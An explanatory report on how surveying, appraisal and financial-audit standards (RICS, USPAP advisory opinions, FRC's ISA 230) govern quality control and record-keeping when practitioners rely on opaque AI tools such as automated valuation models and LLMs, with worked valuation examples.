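# Quality control and record-keeping for AI-assisted professional judgement, and their use in auditing AI systems

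## What do professions require of judgement, and what does an opaque tool change?

A professional judgement is a decision that a qualified practitioner makes using knowledge, skill, experience and scepticism, and is accountable for. Valuers make such judgements when they price a house, and financial auditors when they decide whether a company's accounts contain serious errors. Actuaries, lawyers and forensic scientists make them too. Rules about how to reach these decisions, and what to record about them, long predate today's software. Practitioners now also use opaque tools, which are software that turns inputs into outputs by a process the user cannot follow, either because the process is too complex or because the software's maker keeps it secret.

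Some of these tools return a single figure that can later be compared with an outcome. The standard example is an automated valuation model (AVM), a program that estimates a property's value from data. Lenders use AVMs to decide on loans and to monitor the loans they already hold, according to the rule on AVMs from the FDIC, a US bank regulator, and its fellow agencies. Other tools are open-ended and return text or actions with no single correct form. Most of these run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text, writes its answers and can direct other software.

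Suppose an AVM values a three-bedroom house at 300,000. A surveyor also gives the photographs and notes from an inspection to an LLM, which writes a two-page condition report: sound roof, slight damp in the back bedroom, no signs of movement in the walls. Two months later the house sells for 285,000, so the AVM's figure was 15,000 above the sale price, or about 5%. One sale proves little, since a hurried seller may accept less than the market would pay, but the errors over many sales form a track record. No comparable event shows whether the condition report was right. Somebody would have to walk through the house and look for both errors and omissions, and omissions are harder to find. Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, writing for the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), give the example of an AI system that summarises a lease quickly but misses how an unusual break clause, a term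 that allows the lease to end early, affects the client.

### Where the rules get their force

A professional standards body writes the rules by which a profession works. Its power over practitioners comes from different places in different professions.

RICS is a membership body that regulates its members and firms worldwide. In *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, the RICS standard on AI, Pullinger and Rowlands (2025) use "must" for requirements and "should" for best practice. Members have to comply with the requirements, but may depart from best practice if they achieve the same outcome or a better one another way. RICS takes the relevant standards into account when it decides in disciplinary proceedings whether a member acted competently, and Pullinger and Rowlands think a judge would probably do the same. A surveyor whose valuation goes wrong may therefore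 have to defend it against the standard both in disciplinary proceedings and in court.

British auditors answer to the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets auditing standards, monitors audit quality and takes enforcement action. Much of the text of its standards comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards gain legal force when national authorities adopt them. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230 (Revised June 2016) Audit Documentation* (2025) and its Australian counterpart, the AUASB's *Compiled Auditing Standard ASA 230* (2022), are both based on the same international standard on audit documentation. The requirements are mandatory, but in exceptional circumstances a British auditor may depart from one. The auditor must then record the reasons and show how the substitute work achieved the same aim.

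In the United States, where valuers are called appraisers, the law enforces standards written by a private board. The Appraisal Standards Board, part of the Appraisal Foundation, publishes the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP). The federal statute behind the Virginia Real Estate Appraiser Board's *Real Estate Appraiser Board Rules and Regulations* requires real estate appraisals to follow USPAP, and the state board includes that requirement in its own regulations. The Appraisal Standards Board also issues advisory opinions, which illustrate how USPAP applies to a situation but create no new standards. Ignoring an advisory opinion is therefore a violation only if the conduct also breaches USPAP itself.

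### Why the route matters as well as the result

For auditors, the FRC (2022) defines professional judgement as applying training, knowledge and experience, within the relevant standards, to make informed decisions about what to do. The definition does not require the decision to prove right, so counting errors is not enough to assess an auditor's judgement.

Counting errors does not work as a test of judgement, most plainly because the result often comes late or never. A lender needs a value for the house this week, but the owner may not sell for twenty years. Luck can also hide errors. An AVM that credits the house with a garage it lacks, and overlooks an extension it has, may still match the sale price exactly. A disciplinary panel that looked only at the price would learn nothing about how the next valuation will go. Conversely, hindsight can make a careful valuation look foolish after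 a market crash that nobody foresaw.

The FRC's material for auditors lists biases that affect even highly skilled and experienced people. They include availability bias (giving too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily), confirmation bias (favouring information that fits an existing belief) and groupthink (letting a team's wish to agree suppress individual doubt). People have difficulty noticing their own biases, which is one reason to make practitioners set out their reasoning where a colleague can see it.

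The FRC also considers that documenting a significant judgement reinforces its quality, and that notes made at the time are likely to be more accurate than notes made later. The point about timing is hard to dispute. It is plausible that writing improves the judgement, but this is a regulator's expectation rather than an experimental result, and a practitioner can just as well write down reasons for a conclusion they have already settled on. The FRC accepts that auditors cannot practicably document every matter they consider or every judgement they make.

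### Quality control and the work file

Firms meet these expectations through quality control and record-keeping, which are easy to confuse. Quality control is the policies, tests and reviews a firm uses to keep its work up to standard. Much of it happens before a job begins, when the firm decides which tools its staff may use and for what, trains the staff and tries out the tools. Other checks cover many jobs at once. For example, a firm that produces too many AI outputs to read may have a person check a random selection, called a dip sample.

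Record-keeping documents a single job for people who later need to understand it. Appraisers call this record the workfile, and financial auditors call it the audit file. The FRC considers an audit file sufficient if an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit could understand the procedures, the evidence, and the significant judgements behind the conclusions. The file has to identify who did the work and who reviewed it. If the audit team found information that conflicts with its final conclusion on a significant matter, the file has to show how the team dealt with the conflict. An auditor may clarify the file in conversation, but the FRC does not accept an oral explanation on its own as adequate support.

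Neither practice can replace the other. Suppose the AVM overvalues every house beside a new motorway by 8%. A firm that keeps excellent files but never tests the model will repeat the error in hundreds of them. If the firm instead tests the model thoroughly but keeps no files, it may know that the model performs well on average, but not why one of its surveyors accepted a valuation of 300,000 for a house with a failing roof. Internal reviewers and outside inspectors also use the files for quality control.

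### Transparent, reviewable, calibrated

From these practices come three demands that a profession can make of a judgement, with or without a machine involved.

A judgement is *transparent* if the people who rely on it can learn what the practitioner did and why. According to *Documenting significant professional judgements in an ISA (UK) audit*, a guide from the ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, auditing standards make auditors responsible for exercising judgement in a transparent and justifiable manner. Transparency in this sense concerns the practitioner's work and differs from explainability, which is a property of the tool. A surveyor can use an automated valuation model that nobody outside its maker understands and still tell the client that they used it, how much the valuation relies on it and what other evidence supports the figure.

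How much to disclose depends on the reader. Under the Appraisal Standards Board's March 2026 draft of Advisory Opinion 41, on technology, an appraiser who writes the formulas in a spreadsheet need not mention the spreadsheet (reproduced in Nebraska Real Property Appraiser Board, 2026). If the appraiser could not fully see the process that produced the output, the report may have to mention the tool so that readers understand how its output entered the valuation. The Appraisal Standards Board adopted the opinion on 16 April 2026, according to a newsletter in the May papers of the Nebraska Real Property Appraiser Board (2026).

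A judgement is *reviewable* if a competent outsider, like the FRC's imagined auditor, can reconstruct it from the record. A client reading a valuation report needs the main reasons, but a reviewer also needs the evidence for and against them.

A practitioner's judgements are *calibrated* if their stated confidence matches results. About 80% of the things the practitioner calls 80% likely should happen. Suppose a valuer gives a price range for each of 100 houses, with 80% confidence in each range. About 80 of the sale prices should fall within their ranges. If the errors are independent of one another, the standard deviation of that count, the usual measure of chance scatter, is the square root of 100 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is 4. A count of 75 is therefore unremarkable, but a count of 60 is strong evidence of overconfidence. With only ten houses, the expected count is 8 and the standard deviation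 is about 1.3, so even a count of 6 is weak evidence. A general fall in prices would break the assumption of independence, because it would push many sale prices below their ranges together.

Calibration also does not reward precision. A valuer who is 99% sure that the house is worth between 50,000 and 2 million may be perfectly calibrated, but the range is too wide to be useful. Testing calibration requires a stated probability. "No signs of movement in the walls" comes without one, so nobody can test the calibration of the LLM's report until someone attaches probabilities to its sentences and then inspects the walls.

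Meeting one of these demands does not guarantee meeting the others. A surveyor may tell the client everything about the automated valuation model (AVM) and keep a full file, yet claim 95% confidence in ranges that are right only 70% of the time. An AVM with well-calibrated ranges may still leave no record explaining its figure for a particular house.

### What opacity takes away

A tool can be opaque because it is secret or because it is complex. A very simple valuation model might start at 80,000, add 2,000 for each square metre of floor, and add 20,000 for a garage, so that a house of 100 square metres with a garage comes to 300,000. A surveyor can redo that sum, and can object that garages fetch less in this street. There is no comparable sum to check in a model that combines thousands of decision trees, or in an LLM with billions of internal numbers. Even a developer with access to every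 one of those numbers may be unable to explain why the model produced a given output.

Even with the simple sum, the surveyor sees only the total if the vendor keeps the 2,000 and the 20,000 secret. *Show Me Your Secrets* (Vogt, 2022) describes trade secrets as an increasingly popular form of protection in the AI industry, while demands for transparency are also growing. A model can be both secret and very complex. A contract or a court order can require the vendor to disclose a trade secret, but the surveyor may still not understand a very complex model after full disclosure.

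Relying on a software product's output was no defence even when software was far simpler. The Appraisal Standards Board's *Advisory Opinion 18 (AO-18)*, from 1997, describes an imagined product called Blue Box. To save money, a client wants an appraiser to base the value on Blue Box alone. The developer believes that appraisers cannot understand the technology and need not know how it makes its thirteen adjustments. The board advises the appraiser to learn how Blue Box works and judge whether its output is credible for the job. An appraiser who cannot understand it should raise the matter with the client, and may have to change the scope of the work or decline it. The board later explained that an automated valuation model (AVM) delivers an estimate or a calculation, while an appraisal is an opinion of value that a person reaches through judgement and experience.

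The same rule applies to judgement made without AI. The ICAEW guide reminds auditors that they may not use professional judgement to justify a decision that the facts and evidence do not otherwise support. "In my judgement" and "the software said so" are both inadequate justifications because neither points to evidence. Courts have been reaching the same view about lawyers and litigants. Sawhney and colleagues cite a public database that by early 2026 listed more than 1,300 cases worldwide, typically involving AI-generated material submitted to a court, often with fabricated citations. They add that sanctions have escalated sharply.

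Professionals have also always relied on things they did not make. According to the Nebraska Real Property Appraiser Board papers, the Appraisal Standards Board's draft Advisory Opinion 41 treats a rate from generative AI exactly like a published rate from a data vendor, as only information until the appraiser has analysed it. The draft would let appraisers use a tool whose inner process they cannot observe, and generally would not require them to reverse engineer it. But they could rely on the tool only if they had understood that its logic, method and data were appropriate, and nobody can confirm that by inspecting logic they cannot see.

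That leaves evidence from outside the tool. The draft suggests comparing the output with other credible sources, examining the data behind it, or redoing the analysis by a method the appraiser controls. For the house, that might mean comparing the 300,000 figure with recent sales in the street and checking the back bedroom with a damp meter. An LLM will also write an explanation on request, but that explanation is another output that needs checking. The surveyor has the same duty as with the spreadsheet, but meeting it takes different evidence, and gathering that evidence can use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

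### Two meanings of audit

In this report, "audit" can mean a financial audit or an audit of an AI system, and the two are easy to confuse. A financial audit is an independent examination of an organisation's accounts, and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 200* (2022) sets out the auditor's overall responsibilities. An auditor who has an LLM read a thousand leases to find out what a company owes its landlords is still doing a financial audit, because the auditor is examining the accounts and using the LLM as a tool.

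An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of what its developer or user claims about it, against stated criteria. If the vendor of the AVM advertises that nine in ten of its valuations fall within 10% of the sale price, an auditor might test that claim on sales the vendor never saw. The auditor may well use other AI tools to do the testing, which raises questions about the opacity of both the system under test and the tools used to test it.

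The same rules do not cover both kinds of work. The FRC wrote its documentation standard for audits of financial statements, not for audits of a vendor's accuracy claims. Appraisers faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1990s. In Advisory Opinion 18, the Appraisal Standards Board considered an appraiser whose client asks for an analysis of how effective an automated valuation model is for a stated use, which amounts to a modest audit of the model. The appraiser had to be competent and impartial, and needed at least a basic understanding of how the model worked. But the board acknowledged that its appraisal standards, USPAP, contained no specific performance standards for the analysis itself.

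## What must surveyors and appraisers check and write down?

RICS and the Appraisal Standards Board both hold practitioners responsible for their work, whatever software helped produce it. RICS regulates firms as well as individual members, and much of what it requires must be in place before a job begins. A surveying firm that uses an LLM to draft condition reports must therefore keep several standing records about the tool. The Board's standards, USPAP, bind the individual appraiser, and their duties apply to each assignment and its workfile. An American appraiser using the same tool may therefore have nothing to record until its output is used in an appraisal.

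### When the RICS standard applies

The RICS standard on AI took effect on 9 March 2026. Its definition of AI, taken from the OECD, covers any system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, including machine-learned AVMs as well as LLMs. The standard applies only to outputs that materially affect a surveying service. Pullinger and Rowlands's examples are a summary of documents that a surveyor relies on when writing a report, text that makes up a significant part of an opinion, and a recommendation about which part of a building to investigate for a fault. The LLM's condition report on the three-bedroom house is clearly material.

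Office tasks are harder to classify. In its published answers to members' questions, RICS treats booking meeting rooms as incidental, but says that a customer-service chatbot or an assistant that drafts emails to clients may have a material impact. The firm decides whether the impact is material, and RICS's Regulatory Tribunal can overrule it.

A firm that decides its use of AI is material must record the decision and the reasons. The standard does not require a firm to record a decision that the use is *not* material, although that decision releases the firm from almost all the other requirements. A careful firm will also record this second kind of decision, because if the tribunal later disagreed with it, the firm would otherwise have neither the required records nor any evidence that it had considered the question.

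Members who use AI must also have a baseline understanding of the main types of system and how each can fail, the risks of error and bias, and the risks to data. RICS does not expect them to become computer scientists.

### The written case for a tool

Before using a material AI system, a firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the task. Pullinger and Rowlands require the firm to consider its services, the nature of the task, the alternatives, the effects on the environment and stakeholders, the data risks, and the likelihood and consequences of error and bias. For condition reports, the alternatives might be dictation software or a template of standard paragraphs, and an error might leave a buyer paying for a roof repair that the report should have mentioned. A standing policy that the firm reviews periodically is enough, so it does not have to repeat the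 assessment for every house.

The comparison can be difficult. According to RICS, vendors often describe a product as "AI-powered" without explaining which functions use AI, and the AI may be a small part of a larger program. RICS also warns that people often overstate the value of AI where a simpler method might achieve the same result.

The firm must then keep a register of its material AI systems. Each entry gives the system, its purpose, the date of first use and the date of the next review. Recording the purpose matters because one LLM can do many jobs, and its mistakes have different consequences in each. If the firm approved it for condition reports, where it might miss a patch of damp, and a surveyor starts using it to summarise leases, where it might miss a break clause, the register shows that nobody has assessed the new use.

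Written policies must accompany the register. They set out who is responsible and liable for buying and using AI, what training those people receive at least once a year, and how human judgement enters the process. They must also include guidance for staff on spotting and reducing risks.

### The risk register and confidential data

A separate risk register must cover at least bias, erroneous outputs, gaps in what the firm knows about the system and its training data, and the system's retention or use of data the firm enters. For each risk, Pullinger and Rowlands require a description, its likelihood and impact, a plan to manage it, the firm's appetite for it, progress updates, and a red, amber or green rating or similar. The people who make decisions about the firm's use of AI must review the register at least quarterly.

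The AVM that overvalues houses beside a new motorway by 8% would value a house worth about 278,000 at 300,000, and a lender might then lend against 22,000 of value that does not exist. The firm could rate the risk red and send a surveyor to every house near the motorway. But it can make this entry only if somebody has compared the AVM's figures with sales in those streets. Without that comparison, the firm may just be rereading the same guess at each quarterly review.

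Firms may not upload private or confidential data to an AI system unless the affected stakeholders have given express written consent in advance. The firm must also first take reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the upload poses no unacceptable risk. The buyer usually commissions a house survey, but the seller may still live in the house, and a photograph of a bedroom can show family pictures or medicines. The buyer's consent probably does not cover the seller's private information. Cropping the photograph may be easier than getting the seller's consent too.

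### Questions for the supplier

A firm that buys an AI system from someone else must send the supplier written questions, follow them up in writing as necessary, and record and assess the answers. Pullinger and Rowlands set a minimum list:

- the system's environmental impact
- the stakeholders who took part in its development
- its compliance with data and confidentiality law
- the permissions obtained for using data about individuals
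- the accuracy, relevance and diversity of the training data, including known gaps and risks of bias
- the type and extent of the supplier's liability

Many suppliers will not answer a firm's questions in full. RICS observes that buyers of third-party tools generally receive marketing material, use cases and high-level documentation. When information is missing, the firm must identify the risks this creates and enter them in its risk register. It may also consult public information or take legal advice. The present rule lets a firm record an unanswered question as an amber risk and still buy the tool, though a ban on buying from such suppliers might exclude much of the market.

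No question on the list covers how often the tool's outputs are wrong. Accurate training data does not guarantee accurate outputs, since a model trained on flawless sales records can still misvalue a converted chapel if those records include few chapels. The firm must record the extent of any practical testing of the tool's fitness for purpose. Read literally, this requires only a record of how much testing took place, so a firm that did none could comply by writing "none".

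### The reliability decision

Once the tool produces a material output, the surveyor has to decide whether it is reliable and put the decision in writing. Pullinger and Rowlands specify five parts. For the LLM's report on the three-bedroom house, they might read as follows:

- **Assumptions:** the inspection notes and photographs cover every room, and the LLM received all of them.
- **Areas of concern:** the report calls the roof sound and finds no signs of movement in the walls. The supplier has not disclosed what data the LLM learned from.
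- **Reason for each concern:** the photographs show only the front slope of the roof, the notes record no check for cracks behind the wardrobes, and the LLM may have learned from houses of a different construction.
- **What could lessen each concern:** photographs of the rear slope, a second visit to check the walls, and a comparison with reports that surveyors wrote on similar local houses.
- **Effect on overall reliability:** the statements about the roof and walls lack support. The surveyor can reasonably use the rest of the report once those statements have come out.

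The record must name an appropriately qualified surveyor who prepared or supervised the decision and accepts responsibility for the output's use. RICS wants a name partly for accountability and partly so that someone can explain the decision later. A trainee can write the first version but cannot assign responsibility to "the team" or the software.

These headings work better for finding errors than omissions. A surveyor can question the sentence about the walls, but if the LLM left out a cracked lintel, there is no sentence to question. Only the assumption about complete notes and photographs comes close to addressing this. To find the omission, the surveyor has to check that each defect in the inspection notes appears in the report.

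If the surveyor decides that an output cannot reasonably serve its intended purpose, the client must receive that conclusion in writing, with the reasons or a summary of them. Read literally, this duty covers even a bad draft that the surveyor threw away and replaced by hand. The rule requires unusual openness with clients, but it also gives a busy surveyor a reason to edit a doubtful output and call it usable.

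### High volumes

It is impractical to write down a decision on every output when a lender wants AVM figures for 40,000 houses. Pullinger and Rowlands accept that individual scrutiny is generally neither necessary nor proportionate for automated or high-volume work. Firms must instead take randomised dip samples at regular intervals.

Random selection matters because staff who choose their own cases may pick streets they know or reports that are easy to check. RICS does not specify how large the sample should be, how often to take one, or how many errors mean a firm must stop using the tool. The firm remains accountable for every output, including the thousands that nobody reads, so a homeowner can hold it to account for a wrong valuation that was never sampled.

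### What clients learn

Before a firm uses a material AI system, it must tell clients in writing when and for what purpose it will use it. The terms of engagement must identify which parts of the service involve AI and explain how a client can contest its use or seek redress. They must also state the extent of the firm's professional indemnity cover for AI, if that information is available, and whether and how the client can opt out, though the firm doesn't have to offer an opt-out.

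On request, the firm must also provide written information about the type of system, its basic workings and limitations, the checks made before using it, how its risks are managed, and the decisions made about the reliability of its output. A buyer who discovers a leaking roof can therefore ask what the surveyor concluded about the LLM's report. Because surveyors know this when they write the record, some may take more care over it, while others may write as little as possible.

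RICS does not prescribe a form for these records. They need only show that the member or firm has met the requirements, and members and firms do not have to print and file everything.

### No required error rate

None of these duties requires a firm to measure how often a tool is wrong. Suppose one firm's AVM misses the sale price by more than 10% in five cases in a hundred, and another firm's does so in forty. Both firms can have a complete register, a file of letters to the supplier, a quarterly review and a named surveyor. Both can take dip samples without calculating an error rate from them.

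There are reasons for leaving out a number. Pullinger and Rowlands describe the document as a conduct standard that does not cover the technical use of specific forms of AI. RICS plans to add practical help through training and supporting materials, which it can update more often. No single threshold could suit an AVM, a lease summary and a recommendation to investigate a chimney. But RICS could have required firms to measure and state an error rate without setting a maximum. A disciplinary panel may partly fill the gap by asking whether a reasonably competent firm would have used an AVM for two years without comparing its valuations with sale prices.

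Firms that build their own tools must also record the system's application, its risks and benefits, and other ways of doing the same task before general deployment. They must assess its sustainability, involve a diverse range of stakeholders, and have a process for checking the quality of the development data. Here too, the standard explicitly requires checks on the data but does not specify a test of finished valuations against sale prices.

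### The American rules and their advisory opinions

USPAP has no equivalent of the firm's AI register. Its Competency Rule requires an appraiser to identify the problem properly, have the knowledge and experience to complete the assignment competently, and recognise and comply with applicable laws. Its Record Keeping Rule requires a workfile with the information needed to support the appraiser's conclusions and show compliance with USPAP, or references to where that information is.

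The board has written three advisory opinions that apply these rules to valuation software. Opinion 18 covers AVMs. Opinion 37, from 2018, covers tools that calculate part of a valuation, such as regression software that can estimate from past sales how much a garage adds to a price. Opinion 41 covers all kinds of technology and takes over the subjects of the other two. The board issued a first draft of Opinion 41 in January 2026 and a revised one, the Appraisal Standards Board's *Second Exposure Draft* (2026), on 12 March.

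Hogan (2026) reports in *Why Advisory Opinion 41 Matters to Real Estate Appraisers* that the board has since adopted Opinion 41 and retired the two older opinions. Hogan is chief appraiser at Valligent and uses part of the article to promote the company's approach. The Nebraska newsletter gives the adoption date as 16 April, but the board had planned to hear spoken comments at a public meeting a week later, so the date may be wrong. In December 2026, The Appraisal Foundation's *Discussion and Exposure Drafts* page still offered the March draft and did not mention the adoption. The adopted wording may differ from that draft in places.

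### When a figure becomes an appraisal

USPAP defines assignment results as the appraiser's own opinions or conclusions, so under the March draft an AVM's figure is not an assignment result, however accurate it is. An appraiser may breach the Ethics Rule by presenting the figure as their own conclusion, or the Competency Rule by relying on it without understanding the tool's capabilities and limitations.

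Opinion 18 describes a staff appraiser who enters a client's property details into an AVM and passes on the result without applying any judgement. The Appraisal Standards Board regards this person as only an operator of the software, who should not comment on the result's credibility or attach an appraiser's certification. Any document the operator signs should make that limited role clear. Similarly, under International Valuation Standard 105, on valuation models, a model such as an AVM cannot produce a valuation that complies with the international standards unless a valuer applies professional judgement.

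The same figure of 300,000 can therefore be raw output in one document and an appraisal in another, so a lender has to look at what the appraiser did with it to tell which it is.

The appraiser's duties depend partly on the tool's role. If an appraiser asks an LLM how much a garage adds to prices in a town, the LLM is a source of data, and the appraiser has to evaluate whether its answer is reliable and relevant. If the appraiser instead supplies sixty local sales and asks the LLM to estimate the effect of a garage, the LLM is an analytical aid, and the appraiser has to use it competently, know its limitations and judge whether the result is credible. According to the March draft, one tool can play both roles. This may be difficult to avoid with an LLM, because its estimate may reflect what it learned in training as well as the sixty sales, and the appraiser cannot easily separate the influence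 of each.

### Reliable enough for what?

Testing a tool for one job does not establish that it is reliable enough for another. Opinion 18 describes an appraiser who has found Orange Box AVM reliable enough for a lender that offers credit secured on people's homes. Another client then wants a relocation appraisal of an identical house in the same subdivision, using Orange Box alone. The lender mainly cares whether the borrower can repay and treats the house as a secondary safeguard. The relocation client expects the house to be sold soon, so an error would affect that client immediately. The Appraisal Standards Board advises the appraiser to decide again whether the output is reliable enough.

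By the same reasoning, an appraiser may use a colleague's regression model in a different market, but only after understanding how it works and testing it independently there. The March draft also lets an appraiser reuse earlier tests if they are still current and relevant, but warns that it may not be enough to state that the tool passed tests in the past.

An AVM that performs well on average can still be wrong about one house. Under Opinion 18, the appraiser decides whether to rely on an AVM's output, whatever its overall test results. An AVM that is usually within 5% of the sale price may have no information about a failing roof, and an appraiser who has seen the roof should not accept the estimate just because the AVM is usually accurate. The board has a better reason than RICS for not setting a single error rate, because it ties the required reliability to each client's use. But it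 leaves the appraiser to decide how much evidence of reliability to collect.

### How much must an appraiser understand?

The drafting of Opinion 41 exposed a disagreement about how deeply appraisers must understand their tools. Under Opinion 18, appraisers were expected to have a basic understanding of an AVM. They should be able to describe its overall process and know which characteristics it analyses and how the analysis is tested for accuracy, but they did not need to know or explain the algorithm.

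The January draft of Opinion 41 required appraisers to "understand" a technological tool. The Appraisal Standards Board received 37 comment letters and found the response strongly supportive overall. But the passage on understanding drew the most comments, because people feared that it would demand an engineer's knowledge. The National Association of Realtors (NAR), a trade association, was among the organisations that wanted changes. In its February notice, NAR described the guidance as helpful in general (NAR, 2026), and in a later notice it recalled that it had identified potentially confusing language (NAR, 2026).

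The board agreed that it needed to be more precise. Under the March revision, appraisers must know what the tool is designed to do, recognise its limitations, understand at a functional level how it processes information, and evaluate whether its output is credible for the assignment. They do not have to be able to design or build a system. NAR praised the added clarity. In its April newsletter, the National Association of Appraisers (NAA, 2026) welcomed a functional standard of competence in place of an engineering one, but told members that some operational questions remained open.

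The new wording suits regression software better than it suits an LLM. Opinion 37 describes an appraiser who uses a program to estimate how much an in-ground pool adds to a house's price. The program also reports a standard deviation. The appraiser does not know the term, assumes that a large one is good, and adopts the adjustment. If the adjustment is 15,000, a standard deviation of 2,000 suggests fairly consistent evidence, while one of 14,000 suggests that the average may be a poor estimate for this pool. The Appraisal Standards Board treats the appraiser's mistake, which a basic statistics course would have prevented, as a breach of the Competency Rule.

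An LLM that puts the pool at 15,000 may give no such warning. An appraiser who knows what the LLM is for, and that it sometimes invents plausible figures, still may not know whether this figure is invented. The appraiser therefore has to rely mostly on evaluating the output. In the March draft's example, an appraiser asks an LLM what drives demand in a market, knowing that the tool sometimes omits recent local developments. The appraiser may not rely on the answer as the only way to identify demand, and must verify and analyse it before using it.

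The draft also allows tools with errors that the appraiser may be unable to detect, and leaves the appraiser responsible for relying on them. The alternatives would be worse for the client, even if this rule can look unfair to the appraiser. If the responsibility passed to the vendor, the appraiser would have less reason to check, and a ban on such tools would exclude many of the databases that appraisers already use. The rules are weaker on how much checking they require. USPAP's test for the scope of an appraiser's work depends partly on what peers would do in similar assignments. If most appraisers came to accept an LLM's adjustments after a quick glance, that comparison would offer little protection. Protection would then depend mostly on the board's other requirement, that relevant evidence and logic support the result.

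### Clients' conditions and confidences

Clients sometimes ban AI or insist on a particular tool. In both cases, the Appraisal Standards Board asks whether the appraiser can still produce credible results. A blanket ban may cover more than the client intended. For example, a multiple listing service, the shared database in which agents advertise homes for sale, may use AI to classify properties or check listings. If the ban covers that database and no other credible source exists, the appraiser cannot do the job. If a client demands an AVM whose output is inappropriate, the appraiser must agree a different scope of work or decline.

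The March draft requires less disclosure than the RICS standard, under which a firm must tell the client in advance about every material use of AI. Under the draft, an appraiser must report a tool only if omitting it would make the report unclear, inaccurate or misleading. An appraiser who uses an LLM to check a draft report for arithmetic mistakes need not mention it. A client can require disclosure by contract, but the board treats that as a business matter outside USPAP unless the required statement would itself be misleading.

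Confidentiality rules apply even to tools that the report does not mention. Under the Ethics Rule, appraisers must protect confidential information and assignment results. A draft appraisal contains an assignment result, the opinion of value. Pasting the draft into an online grammar checker may therefore disclose protected material, even though the checker contributes nothing to the valuation and needs no entry in the workfile. An appraiser who cannot take reasonable steps to protect the material from unauthorised access must not enter it into the tool. An appraiser who uses a system knowing that it may improperly disclose confidential information may be grossly negligent.

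RICS requires written consent before a firm uploads confidential data, whereas the American rule requires that the disclosure be permitted and the safeguards reasonable. American appraisers may have less paperwork, but they have to find out what the vendor does with the data.

### What goes into the workfile

What an appraiser must record depends on what the tool's output contributed to the appraisal. If the appraiser relied on the output, the workfile must show how it affected the conclusion. When an LLM produces an adjustment for a garage, the Appraisal Standards Board suggests that this might mean keeping the output, the data supplied, enough of the prompts to show how the appraiser instructed the system, and an explanation of how the appraiser used the answer. A report that already contains this information clearly enough may serve as the record. The appraiser usually does not have to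 keep the tool's code or technical specifications.

Whether output that the appraiser reviewed and rejected belongs in the workfile depends on the scope of work, the practice of peers and the expectations of intended users. Suppose the appraiser asks the LLM three times what the garage is worth and receives 12,000, 20,000 and 27,000. A workfile that contains only the 20,000 makes the evidence look firmer than it was. The draft suggests a short explanation for rejecting an output, especially where the rejection affects the conclusions, and that seems to cover the other two answers. But it does not plainly require appraisers to keep every attempt. British auditors have a clearer duty to account for conflicting information.

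The opinions also differ in how strongly they recommend reporting the software version. Opinion 18 advises appraisers to cite an AVM's name and version in the report and briefly describe its methods and assumptions. Opinion 37 suggests that the report may include the inputs, the data source, the output, the software version and the date of the analysis. The March draft of Opinion 41 says only that appraisers may consider disclosing the software, its version if relevant, and the date.

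Opinion 37 also explains why these details cannot guarantee that anyone can repeat the analysis. The vendor may refine the algorithm or be replaced, and the same inputs may then give a different result. Opinion 18 warns that an AVM may be inconsistent even with identical inputs. The March draft contains no comparable warning about reproducing an output. LLMs make the problem more common, because they can answer the same question differently minutes apart and vendors replace them often. A reviewer who opens the file two years later may be unable to obtain the 20,000 again. The saved output can prove only what the LLM produced that day, so the reviewer would need the sales and reasoning kept with it to judge whether the appraiser was right to use it.

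## What must financial auditors keep on file when AI did part of the work?

A financial auditor's file also has to make sense to a reader who cannot run the software again. An appraiser's workfile supports one opinion about one property, while an audit file may support an opinion on hundreds of thousands of accounting entries that software sorted in minutes and nobody read in full. British and American auditing standards set a general test of whether an outsider could understand the file, but they don't list what to keep when software has sorted the entries. The FRC has published guidance on how the test applies to AI tools.

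### The experienced-auditor test

International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 230, whose British version the FRC publishes, requires the audit file to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, found and concluded. This applies whatever tools the team used.

This imagined reader has practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of audit processes, the standards, the company's business environment and the accounting issues in its industry. The description does not include knowledge of machine learning, so the file has to explain in an auditor's terms what the tool contributed. Filing a model's technical specification does not meet the test, because the reader might be unable to follow it.

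The audit file must let a reader understand the work, but it need not let them repeat it. With older methods, a record that does the first usually does the second too. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor samples shipping reports and records that the sample started at report 12345 and included every 125th report after it. Anyone with the shipping log could pick the same reports. If a neural network picks 60 entries out of 400,000, no such simple rule describes the selection. The file must still identify the items tested, so the team has to list all 60, and the reader needs some other reason to think they were the right ones to examine.

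Auditors must record the names of the people who did and reviewed the work, with dates, but there is no separate entry for work that software did. Presumably the person who ran the tool counts as having done the work, even if they did nothing else.

British auditors have 60 days from the date of their report to finish assembling the file. After that they may not delete anything until the retention period ends, and they must record the reasons for any later change and who made and reviewed it. Like an appraiser, a team that did not save a tool's output in time may be unable to recreate it.

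### The firm's records and the team's records

ISA 230 applies to individual audits, whereas International Standard on Quality Management (ISQM) 1 applies to the whole firm, as the RICS rules on registers do. According to the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), the British version requires a firm to obtain or develop suitable technology, maintain it and use it, and to document how it has addressed the risk of failing to do so. These records also count as audit documentation, because the British definition includes whatever ISQM (UK) 1 requires.

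Splitting the records this way saves work and leaves each check to the people who can do it. If forty teams use one tool, the firm can test it on many companies' ledgers, which no single team could do. But only the team can check whether its client's ledger arrived with December missing, because the firm's tests of the tool can't reveal that.

*AI in audit* consists of an invented case and a guide to documentation. It covers older kinds of machine learning as well as generative AI. In its announcement, the FRC (2025) stressed that the document is not prescriptive and adds no new requirements, so the FRC still assesses firms only against the standards. It published the document alongside a review of how the six largest firms approve new audit technology. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI* (2026) reports that a second document, on the risks of generative and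 agentic AI, followed in March 2026.

For tools that carry out audit procedures, the FRC divides the records roughly as follows. Certification here means the firm's own process for testing and approving a tool for a stated use. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

| Subject | Firm's central records | File for the individual audit |
|---|---|---|
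| What the tool does | Its function and purpose, and the broad type of technology | A brief account of its function and purpose, the version number, any changes the team made to the tool, and the data or prompts the team entered |
| When to use it | Criteria for suitable use, such as the type of transaction and the state of the data | The team's assessment against those criteria, including how it made sure the data was complete and accurate |
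| How the firm developed it | Reasons for the project, choice and training of the model, sources of data and permission to use them, steps against bias, history of versions | Normally nothing |
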